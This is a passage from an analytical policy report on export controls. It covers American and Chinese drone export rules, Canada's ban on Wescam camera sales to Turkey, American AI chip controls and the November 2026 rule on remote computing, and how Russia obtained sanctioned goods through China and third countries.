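The eightfold difference covers drones from every source and includes any difference in demand, so it does not estimate what China's entry added. The Arab uprisings also began around 2011, and the wars that followed gave several non-democratic governments new reasons to want such weapons. Still, most of the new owners bought drones from China, which makes the researchers' explanation the most convincing one. Nobody can know how many of the 11 would otherwise have found another seller or built their own. The researchers conclude that American restrictions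 did not stop the spread of drones but left America's democratic allies at a disadvantage.

### What the refused buyers did without

The replacements came late and were often worse. The United States was firing missiles from drones in Afghanistan in the early 2000s, so countries that got their first armed drones after 2011 were roughly a decade behind. Defence analysts told Crisis Group that Chinese and Iranian models were less precise and less able to fly long missions at high altitude. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had both bought from China, seem to have considered Turkish drones an upgrade.

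The TB2 is slow, carries little and, in the version Péria-Peigne describes, has no satellite link. He puts its working radius at 150 kilometres, about half of ProPublica's figure. Reuters (2025) reported that in spring 2025 Saudi Arabia, after years of buying Chinese and Turkish drones, asked the United States for more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers. At USD 20 million each, that order would be worth at least USD 2 billion. The American manufacturer had probably missed some earlier Saudi sales without losing the country as a customer.

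ProPublica reports that proliferation experts credit the regime with stemming the spread of Category I systems but fault it for missing smaller drones, which were good enough for many wars. Turkey used TB2s in the conflict for which Washington had refused to arm it, and between 2016 and 2019 it claimed to have "rendered ineffective" more than 400 people in the country's south-east. Ethiopia had drones from Turkey, China and Iran during its war in Tigray, where airstrikes had killed at least 304 civilians by late February 2022, according to the UN. The fraction replaced, *r*, was therefore low for a government that needed a Reaper but close to 1 for a government whose targets had little air defence.

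### The Canadian camera

The TB2 finds its targets and guides its missiles with a unit that combines cameras and a laser. Baykar's catalogue listed only one supplier of the unit, Wescam of Ontario, so Canada appeared able to cut off the supply.

Canada stopped issuing new military export permits for Turkey in October 2019, after Turkish forces entered north-eastern Syria, but left existing permits valid. In April 2020 it began allowing exceptions. That autumn TB2 drones with Wescam cameras appeared over Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan was fighting Armenian forces, and on 5 October the foreign minister suspended the permits. In April 2021 the government cancelled 29 of them, according to Radio Canada International's *Canada cancels 29 high-tech arms exports permits to Turkey* (2021).

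*Canada again shipping UAV sensors to Türkiye*, from the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, argues that the cameras would almost certainly not have reached Azerbaijan if Canada had kept its 2019 restrictions. For at least one camera, evidence in Global Affairs Canada's *Final report* suggests otherwise. Armenian officials published a photograph of a serial number from a wrecked drone, and Wescam matched it to a unit it had delivered in September 2020. The stated end-user was the Turkish navy. The ban on new permits did not stop this delivery because its permit dated from September 2019, the month before the first suspension.

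The review also shows how a supplier can lose control of a component once it is built into a larger product. Baykar had promised not to "divert, re-export or transfer" the cameras. Canadian officials concluded that it had not broken this promise, because a camera built into a drone counts as part of a new product. They thought the Turkish government had arguably broken similar assurances of its own.

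Turkey had an alternative almost ready. On 6 November 2020, 32 days after the suspension, a TB2 fired a missile using CATS, a targeting camera from the Turkish company Aselsan, according to Baykar. Aselsan must have started work on the camera well before the suspension. Making enough of them took longer. Aselsan had delivered 13 by some point in 2021, according to the Turkish defence news site TurDef. By May 2022 it had delivered 40 and could make six a month, or 72 a year, according to Daily Sabah's *Aselsan to ramp up drone electro-optics output, unveil upgraded versions* (2022). Baykar, by contrast, could build more than 200 TB2s a year by September 2022. The German company Hensoldt filled part of the gap with a camera from its South African subsidiary, and said the camera contained no parts under German export control.

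No public test compares the Canadian and Turkish cameras. Turkish officials and companies called CATS a fully adequate replacement, but Turkey kept pressing Canada to resume sales and, according to Project Ploughshares, used its vote on Sweden's NATO membership to secure this. That effort strongly suggests Turkey still wanted the Canadian cameras. Canada lifted the ban in January 2024 and shipped sensors worth up to CAD 123 million to Turkey between June 2024 and March 2025.

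Turkish drone exports did not obviously slow during the ban. ProPublica counted at least 14 countries with TB2s in 2022, and *Produkcja seryjna BM-100* (2024), from the Polish aviation publisher Altair, put Baykar's export customers at 34 in October 2024. The two counts measure slightly different things. The ban may still have delayed individual deliveries, most likely in 2021, when substitutes were scarcest.

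The ban on Wescam's exports lasted 39 months. Canada had exported up to CAD 301 million of these sensors to Turkey over a similar period, from 2017 to early 2020, so the company may have lost roughly that much in sales. Judging by these upper-bound figures, it sold at a higher yearly rate after the ban than before. But it now has a competitor in Aselsan. Baykar says Aselsan's CATS sensor has gone to 12 countries, and Aselsan has since developed a more advanced model, according to Daily Sabah.

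Canada's example also had little influence on other governments. Opposition members of the German parliament called for a halt to exports of key drone parts, but the government did not act, and Hensoldt kept supplying its camera.

### The Austrian engine

An Austrian subsidiary of the Canadian company BRP makes the TB2's engine, the Rotax 912, which is designed for civilian light aircraft. Radio Canada International's *BRP suspends delivery of aircraft engines used in military drones* (2020) reports that BRP suspended deliveries to "countries with unclear usage" in October 2020. This was the company's own decision. Austria's foreign ministry pointed out that the engine was not on the EU control list and needed no permit. The EU's military catch-all did not apply either, because Turkey was not under an arms embargo.

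Some engines had also reached Turkey through Italy, according to Armenpress' *Austrian Rotax suspends supplies of engines used in Turkish Bayraktar drones*. If an Italian dealer exported them, the Italian government rather than the Austrian one would have decided on any licence.

BRP's suspension did not keep Rotax engines out of the TB2 for long, if at all. Altair reports that in October 2024 Baykar was still spending about USD 6 million a year on them, enough for 200 to 300 engines at USD 20,000 to 30,000 each. Rotax engines have also been found in Iranian drones. The War Zone's *Rotax Engine Found In Iranian Mohajer-6 Drone Downed Over Ukraine* mentions front companies, theft and the second-hand market as possible routes.

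Baykar announced in October 2024 that its own engine was ready for mass production, but Haber.aero, a Turkish aviation site, dates the first test flights on a TB2 to April 2025, four and a half years after BRP's suspension. Haluk Bayraktar, Baykar's chief executive, said production volumes had previously been too small to justify the cost. Azman, in *Bayraktar TB2 Flies with the Indigenous TM100 Engine*, describes the new engine as an extra option and a backup against sanctions. The engine probably took longer to replace than the camera because Baykar could still buy the original, so a long replacement time does not always mean that a refusal hurt.

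Other engines have been much harder for Turkey to obtain. Tank engines lack the many civilian buyers and the second-hand market that light-aircraft engines have. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes how German restrictions delayed the Altay battle tank, and how an American refusal to license an engine endangered a Turkish contract with Pakistan. But Pakistan responded by looking to China.

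### Washington changes its reading of the rules

From 2017 the United States asked its partners in the missile regime to relax the rules for some drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Supporters argued that foreign competition was weakening the position of American manufacturers. In July 2020 the Trump administration acted alone and began treating drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, which made them easier to export. Kimball (2020) notes in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* that the move followed years of lobbying by American arms makers.

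On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the department gave American "competitiveness abroad" as one reason. Reuters reported that the change cleared the way for the Saudi order and would also help the UAE and Eastern European countries. Yet the first Trump administration had already approved an armed-drone sale to the UAE after the 2020 change. If the UAE was still struggling to buy five years later, the MTCR's categories cannot have been the only obstacle.

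CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls the 2025 change modest and calls for more radical reform, arguing that spreading American missiles and drones to chosen partners is now part of the solution. The Congressional Research Service notes the opposing view, that the regime's standards work and are worth keeping. Washington has not reversed course since, and in August 2026 CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* reported that Washington wanted to increase drone exports.

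China has revised its own controls. Since 18 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for drones above certain thresholds and for autopilots and engines specially designed for them, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the new rules are stricter for some higher-risk items and lighter for products in wide civilian use. But the commerce ministry has promised to approve applications that meet its requirements, and it is unclear from the rules which buyers it would refuse. It is too early to treat them as a match for the EU's controls, especially now that the United States is trying to sell more drones.

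### Autonomy and software updates

The regime's main thresholds are based on range and payload, so they do not distinguish a drone under a pilot's control from one that selects its own targets. A Bundestag document cites a 2021 news agency report that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, had operated in Libya without human control in the last phase of its mission. In February 2025 Baykar was testing a TB2 with AI flight functions, according to its *Powered by Artificial Intelligence and a Turbo Engine* (2025). Controls on electronic parts would be hard to apply to such drones. ProPublica found that many TB2 components were commercial-grade parts of the kind also used in video cameras and self-driving cars, and that American rules did not restrict their sale to Turkey.

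Software may give the seller more power after delivery than hardware does. Crisis Group says Turkey's customers depend on it for frequent upgrades to the AI-supported software that makes their weapons more precise. A seller could gradually make drones already in service less effective by withholding upgrades, whereas Canada could do nothing about cameras it had already shipped. But Turkey has that power, and the United States gave up any chance of it over these buyers when it declined to sell them drones.

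## American controls on AI chips

In October 2022, the United States began to restrict sales of the best chips for training AI models to Chinese companies. It acted alone, as it had with satellites, but no foreign competitor was ready to supply comparable chips. When the United States would not sell armed drones, by contrast, buyers could turn to China or Turkey. The chip controls are the closest American counterpart to the Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines.

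### Who made AI chips in 2022

Training a large AI model means multiplying huge tables of numbers on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia, a Californian company, designed most of these chips. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, has said it once had 95% of the Chinese market. Its main rivals, AMD and Google, were also American. Huawei had designed its own AI chip, but it lost its manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, in 2020 because of American restrictions.

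Software made Nvidia harder to replace. Researchers had written programs for its CUDA system since 2007, and moving them to another company's chips took a lot of work.

Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC makes the processors and South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that goes with them. The foreign direct product rule still let Washington block the finished chips, because their makers use American technology. CSIS (2025) points out that the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all control chokepoints in this supply chain, which limits what the United States can do alone. This limit matters most for the tools and parts China needs to make its own chips. Washington could restrict finished AI chips without parallel measures by other governments.

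### What China could still buy

The controls depend on technical thresholds. American officials score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 15,824. The first rule covered only chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

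| Nvidia chip | Score | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence required since 2022 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Licence required since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025; Washington agreed to license sales that summer |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

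Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first rule. It was as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. By then the United States had dropped the data-exchange test and brought the H800 under its controls, and Nvidia was selling China the H20. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's score but more memory, so it is poor at training models but quite good at running them. Nvidia was replacing some of the sales that the controls had blocked, as ASML did with its older machines.

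In 2025 the American government also began to take a share of revenue in return for allowing AI chip sales to China. Nvidia agreed to give up 15% of its revenue from H20 sales there, and President Trump later set a 25% share for the much stronger H200. According to CSIS, American officials had not previously treated export controls as something to bargain with.

### The rule on overseas data centres

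Chinese firms can use Nvidia processors without importing them by renting them in overseas data centres, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The newspaper also relays a New York Times report that the operator Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Smuggling also added an unknown number of chips to the supply.

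On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, restricted rentals of computing power to stop companies from getting round the existing limits "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026). Sellers now need a licence to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary, because the rule also applies if the parent company has its headquarters in one of those countries.

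Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s or H200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have been 2.7 times the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

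The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. The new test does not require a data centre's suppliers to get a licence if Chinese customers rent smaller amounts of computing power.

### What earlier controls cost American suppliers

The most careful evidence on firms comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study. It matches the dates on which the Commerce Department put Chinese companies and institutions on its restriction lists with a commercial database of firms' suppliers and customers. It then compares each affected American supplier with similar-sized exporters to China in the same industry whose customers were not listed, from three years before a listing to three years after.

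An analysis of share prices covered 250 cases involving 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 days after a listing, an affected supplier's shares fell by an average of 2.5% relative to wider market movements. Suppliers lost an average of USD 857 million each in market value, or about USD 130 billion in total. That total reflects a fall in investors' estimates of all future profits, so it isn't comparable with a year's lost sales.

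The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, but their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list. They ended 50% to 75% more of these relationships than comparable firms and formed at least 60% fewer new ones in China, perhaps because they feared that a permitted customer would resell the goods. Crosignani and colleagues found no offsetting increase in customers in the United States, Europe or allied Asian countries over the next three years.

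The Chinese companies coped better. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more, especially those in US-allied countries. Europe therefore probably gained some of the business that American firms lost, as Bonnet and colleagues' trade figures for chip-making equipment also suggest.

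These results apply only loosely to AI chips. Most of the listings, such as Huawei's in 2019, came before October 2022, and many of the suppliers made goods with ready substitutes. The analysis may also overstate the effects on revenue and employment, because the researchers left out 17 suppliers whose share price had reacted more strongly to a later listing than to the first. They report that including these suppliers gives similar but less precise results. Counting relationships would also miss extra sales to existing customers, though the fall in revenue suggests that these did not make up for the loss.

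The link between lost sales and less research is more doubtful. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours technology businesses, uses an economic model in which losing the Chinese market reduces chipmakers' revenue and then their research spending. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined actual research spending, patents and managers' statements to investors at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries since 2017, and found no substantial evidence of harm. The AI boom may have hidden some harm, since these companies might have spent even more on research without the controls.

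### Lost sales at a booming company

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of USD 115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Even its revenue from China grew at first, from USD 5.8 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to USD 17.1 billion two years later, although China's share of the total fell from 21% to 13%.

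The controls may still have cost Nvidia money despite growth on this scale, because it might have sold even more without them. That depends largely on whether it could have made more chips. When TSMC and the memory makers were working at full capacity, Nvidia could usually sell a chip that China was not allowed to buy to an American cloud company instead, but when they had capacity to spare, it lost the order.

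Products designed for a single market are harder to sell elsewhere. After Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of USD 4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. In August 2025, Huang put the Chinese market at about USD 50 billion a year if Nvidia could offer competitive products. That equals about 11% of Nvidia's sales at the November 2026 rate. The figure is probably closer to an upper limit, because Huang was arguing for looser controls at the time and his estimate depends on Beijing letting Chinese companies buy freely.

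The new rule on data centres will show how easily other customers can replace Chinese ones. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are already approaching American clients. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip for an hour fell from USD 7.72 at the end of October to USD 7.19 a few weeks later. This 7% fall could have causes other than the rule, and it does not yet suggest that demand has collapsed.

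### Chinese chips

Good figures on Chinese AI chips are scarce, and the most specific are from 2025. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's leading model, the Ascend 910C, combined two processors and had about 80% of the speed of Nvidia's H100. Huawei made up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its 384-chip system was nearly twice as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip system but used about four times as much electricity, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

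Quantity seems to be the bigger problem. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes severe bottlenecks and low yields at Chinese chipmakers to equipment shortages caused by American controls. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the controls, says Huawei is building plants in Shenzhen that could make 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale as early as 2026. TSMC reached that stage in 2018, but the plants could still matter a great deal, since older chips are useful if a country can make enough of them.

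*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how much this production would matter. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, under two scenarios. In the looser scenario, Chinese firms rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. In the stricter one, Washington enforces the new rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

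| American computing power as a multiple of China's in 2030 | Looser controls | Stricter controls |
|---|---|---|
| China's chip production grows slowly | 5 | 17 |
| China's chip production grows quickly | 3 | 5 |

If American computing power is about the same in both scenarios, stricter controls would leave Chinese firms with roughly 70% less computing power in the first row and 40% less in the second. The alternative supplier here is China's own industry. These figures are projections, so the exact multiples deserve little confidence, but even a 40% reduction would be a substantial preventive effect. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would raise the American lead in 2027 from six times China's computing power to twelve.

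### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese companies need chips to build AI models, so the quality of their models is a better guide to what the controls have achieved. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated the lag of open-weight models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears.

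Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap for 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the smaller figures may understate the gap. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

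The gap is small after four years of American chip controls, but it is a poor measure of the controls' effect. By Raschka's calculation, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, even though Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it wants. Money, talent and a company's willingness to release its best work evidently matter too. Chinese firms also had H800s, H20s and rented chips throughout this period. Their progress shows what they could do under controls that left them considerable access to American chips, and is weaker evidence of how they would fare without those chips.

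Some of the progress came from distilling American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on answers from a more capable one, which saves a lot of computing. The Business Times reports that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have made this harder and helped to delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI. According to one of the newspaper's unnamed sources, the new computing restrictions could push its release into 2027.

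Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter. Suppose each new Moonshot model is two months behind at release. With releases every six months, the lag would grow to eight months before the next release and average five, while with yearly releases it would grow to fourteen and average eight. Other Chinese companies would release models in between, so the national gap would widen less. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months.

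Moonshot's estimate comes from anonymous sources and describes a complete loss of access, which the rule may not cause. It is still some of the best evidence that the earlier controls left a large gap, because a company that could easily switch to Chinese chips would not expect such a delay.

### How much a delay is worth

Wessner (2026), writing for CSIS in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. The evidence fits that conclusion well, as China has kept improving its AI models and is expanding its chip production. American pressure seems to have encouraged that expansion. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* cites a study in which American controls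 between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations.

Many defenders of the controls would accept most of this, because they also promise a delay. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, says good controls "delay and degrade" China's ability to build advanced AI. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the New York Fed study's authors, accepts that controls cost American firms sales but argues that the firms' position relative to competitors matters more. On this view, the main danger is that foreign firms will make the sales American firms lose and help China catch up, and the remedy is to block those foreign sales too. The MATCH Act is based on the same reasoning.

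The strongest defence of the controls is about timing. AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones. Rhodium describes the view, which it associates with Anthropic and many China hawks, that this process may soon give whoever is ahead a decisive and growing lead. A six-month delay could then matter more than a ten-year delay in an ordinary industry. The same people argue that the United States can slow its own AI development for safety reasons only if China slows down too. If AI progress stays gradual, the delay matters much less, and the incentive the controls give China to build a complete chip industry becomes a more serious drawback.

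Nobody can settle that question yet, but the argument from timing depends on controls working now. For four years, the US government left Chinese firms several legal ways to use American chips. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse it of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" while claiming to want to win the AI race.

Huang and others argued the opposite, that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology and gives Washington leverage. This is doubtful because the Chinese government, as Rhodium notes, is trying to do without American chips to build up its own industry, even when Washington is willing to sell. Permitted sales may slow that effort a little by giving Chinese AI companies better chips, but they also supply the computing power that the controls are meant to deny.

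The deadline of 17 February 2027 for existing data centres will test strict controls better than anything since 2022. If Moonshot is right, its next major model will be late, but it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from the lost chips and how much from the new safeguards against distillation.

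## Controls on Russia: a large coalition without China

The United States imposed its AI chip controls alone at first. By contrast, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, about forty economies, including the whole EU, restricted exports to Russia, most of them within months. China did not join them, and neither did Turkey, Kazakhstan or the United Arab Emirates. Because nearly every advanced economy took part, the case comes close to isolating the effect of one very large manufacturer staying out.

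### The coalition and its list

Counts of the coalition's members vary. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly study from the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), lists the EU and 11 others, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, or 38 members if each EU state is counted separately. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) counts 45. These bans are sanctions under EU law, so Russia could not block them with its veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

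The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan share a list of Common High Priority items, the goods that matter most to Russia's weapons industry. It has 50 types of goods in six tiers. The first tier is integrated circuits, which guided weapons need and Russia does not make in the required quality or number. The second covers other electronics, such as parts for wireless communication and satellite navigation. The next two contain further components, from digital cameras to bearings, and the last two contain computer-controlled machine tools and equipment for making and testing electronics. Each type is a customs category, so one entry can cover chips for both missiles and washing machines.

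### How much still arrives

*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed evidence. It matches a record of which products each of 35 countries banned, and when, to Russian customs records up to December 2023. The bans covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value. The paper compares banned trade flows, such as imports of a particular machine part from Germany, with flows that were not banned, while allowing for shocks that hit a whole country or a whole product.

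Banned flows fell by 55% on average relative to other flows, and by 72% by the end of 2023. Imports of the same products from friendly countries such as China and Turkey rose by about 140%, from a much lower base. Imports of sanctioned products from all sources fell by 27% relative to other products, or by about 18% under a second method based on the date of each ban. Egorov and colleagues conclude that trade through other countries made up for roughly half of the loss, so the fraction replaced, *r* in the earlier model, was about 0.5.

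Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports lost about 14% of their revenue compared with similar firms, and the loss was nearly 18% in science and technology. Competitors did not make up the difference. Firms with military contracts did no better than the rest.

The evidence on the high-priority goods alone conflicts. Risinger and Hilgenstock find that the value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period, although the war increased its need for them. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a study from the French research institute CEPII, finds that by 2023 other suppliers had fully replaced the lost volume in 73% of the high-priority categories, compared with 37% of all sanctioned categories.

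Part of the disagreement comes from the data. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics, so KSE relies on other countries' reported exports. The first edition of its *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) acknowledges that this misses a meaningful amount of trade, particularly from China and Hong Kong, so the true fall is probably smaller than KSE's figure. The CEPII study also uses Russian declarations, but it counts categories of goods, so a minor type of bearing weighs as much as processors. Both results could be roughly right if Russia replaced most kinds of goods but not the most valuable ones. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) shows that the trade value of five high-priority goods, including processors and transistors, fell between 2021 and 2024 in both Russian and exporting countries' records.

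Mariani writes in *Export Controls Beyond Security* that EU controls reduced export flows to Russia by 54% relative to 2021. This figure is not evidence of what the controls achieved, because Mariani gives no source or calculation for it and none of the trade studies discussed here contains it. The 55% that Egorov and colleagues found is close, but it covers 35 countries and compares banned flows with unbanned ones. The 54% may instead be the share of the EU's 2021 exports to Russia that the bans cover. Simola puts the unsanctioned part of pre-war EU trade with Russia at 40%, so a banned share in the fifties would be plausible.

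### Trade through third countries

Russia's customs union with Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan has light border checks, which made it an obvious route into Russia for European goods. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) measured this trade in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, using monthly export data from 2017 to 2023. They compared sanctioned goods with other goods, exports to Russia and its neighbours with exports to the rest of the world, and trade before the invasion with trade after it.

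Direct exports from the EU and Britain to Russia more than halved. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose by an extra 20% to 45% compared with other goods, and about half of the unusual trade never appeared in the intended destination's import records. But the increase equalled only about 10% of the fall in direct exports of sanctioned goods. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), a later version of the research, puts this share below 10%, although it exceeded 50% for many individual products. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, the suspicious trade in those goods declined somewhat.

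China matters far more. Its share of Russia's high-priority imports rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. The Warsaw research centre OSW reports that China exported USD 1.9 billion of these goods to Russia in the first half of 2025, about 7% less than a year earlier.

It is harder to tell how much of this trade is Chinese technology and how much is Western technology arriving indirectly. Russian customs records give both the country of origin and the country of shipment. Using these, Egorov and colleagues attribute almost all of the increase in imports from friendly countries to goods made elsewhere, and about two-thirds of it to goods made in the sanctioning countries. *Decision to leave* classifies goods by brand instead, because factories in China make many Western-brand goods. For industrial and dual-use products, Western brands sold through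 intermediaries replaced about a fifth of the lost trade, and brands from neutral countries replaced another 23% to 40%.

The two studies agree that roughly half of the loss remained, but they disagree on how Russia replaced the rest. Their samples differ, and the method of Egorov and colleagues gives small trade flows about as much weight as large ones, which may hide large Chinese sales of a few products. China supplied 95% of Russia's reported imports of static converters, a common power component, in 2025. How Russia replaced the lost goods matters for policy because better enforcement can reduce the trade in Western goods but cannot stop Russia from buying converters that Chinese companies design and build.

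### What Russia pays

*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a Bank of Finland study, found that Russia paid sharply higher prices even for imports from countries that imposed no sanctions. According to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, the study found that Chinese export prices to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, while prices of similar goods for other buyers rose by 9%. Fortune (2025) reports that Turkish prices for sanctioned goods rose by 25% to 55% compared with other exports.

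In the CEPII study, delivered prices of high-priority goods from non-sanctioning countries rose by 122%. Sellers raised their prices by about 45%, and the rest of the increase came from a wider gap between those prices and the delivered cost, which includes transport and insurance. Emlinger and Lefebvre found no sign that re-exported Western goods explained the overall increase in Russia's import prices. With Western competitors gone, the remaining sellers could charge more.

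KSE's newest estimate is that in 2025 Russia paid China four times what China's other customers paid for high-priority goods, a premium of about 300%. But Russia already paid a premium in 2021, and the average gives most weight to cheap items sold in large numbers. Compared with world prices, and counting all suppliers, the premium stayed below 50% for most of the war and seems to have fallen recently. Goods from the sanctioning countries used to cost Russia 78% more on average than goods from elsewhere, so an overpriced Chinese part may cost no more than the Western one it replaced. Russia may therefore have been paying Western prices for inferior goods, which could also explain why Egorov and colleagues found no extra rise in average prices for sanctioned products.

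### Parts in recovered weapons

Risinger and Hilgenstock note that Ukrainian authorities regularly find controlled components from Western companies in Russian weapons. These finds show that Russian designers relied on foreign parts and that at least some of those parts reached the factories. Chips often carry a production date or batch code, and a date after February 2022 shows that the chip did not come from older stock.

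Western parts found in Russian weapons are poor evidence of who broke the rules. A Western brand on a chip does not identify the country that exported it, and a part made before the invasion may have reached Russia legally. Wescam could trace its drone camera by serial number, but makers of ordinary chips seldom track them individually. Investigators also cannot count the weapons that Russia failed to build, and they could find an American processor in a wrecked missile whether the controls had done nothing or halved production.

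Ukraine's military intelligence publishes a list of components that matter for Russian weapons, and Egorov and colleagues used trade data to check whether Russia's imports of the sanctioned ones had fallen. They found no significant decline and, if anything, a relative increase in value. One explanation is that the Russian state protected its supply of the parts it needed most and let civilian firms go short. Another is that wartime demand for these parts grew so much that the bans only prevented a larger increase. The data can't show which is right, but under either explanation the controls don't appear to have cut Russia off from the components they were mainly meant to stop.

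### Chips, bearings and machine tools

The results differ considerably between goods. The table draws mainly on the KSE studies.

| | Chips | Bearings and optical parts | Machine tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Well below the pre-war level in exporters' records | Probably little changed | Imports above the pre-war level |
| Price | One of the smaller Chinese premiums | Significant premium | About four times what China's other customers pay |
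| Delay | Still not fully replaced in 2025 | Some types replaced by 2023 | Chinese suppliers took over in 2022–23 |
| Quality | Probably often the same Western chips | Uncertain | Mixed |

Russia had trouble replacing even common chips, which distributors all over the world sell. China could not supply equivalents for important types of processor and other integrated circuits, so Hong Kong became the main source, probably by re-exporting some Western products. Its sales hardly made up for what Dutch suppliers alone had sold before. Russia had prepared by buying more chips in advance. Its chip imports from the Netherlands rose from about USD 20 million a month in 2021 to USD 63 million that December, about three months' normal supply.

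Bearings were easier for Russia to obtain, and it found suppliers in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand without depending heavily on China. Spending can rise even while supply falls, however. Fortune reports that the unit price of tapered roller bearings nearly quadrupled. At four times the price, a buyer who spends twice as much gets half as many bearings.

The most surprising result is that machine tools are the only tier in which Russia's imports have grown. Coalition countries include the world's best producers and supplied the overwhelming majority of these tools before the war, so the tools looked like a chokepoint. But the coalition was replaceable despite its large market share, because China already had a machine-tool industry that could expand. KSE measures this trade mainly in dollars, so the number of machines may have grown less than the spending, or not at all.

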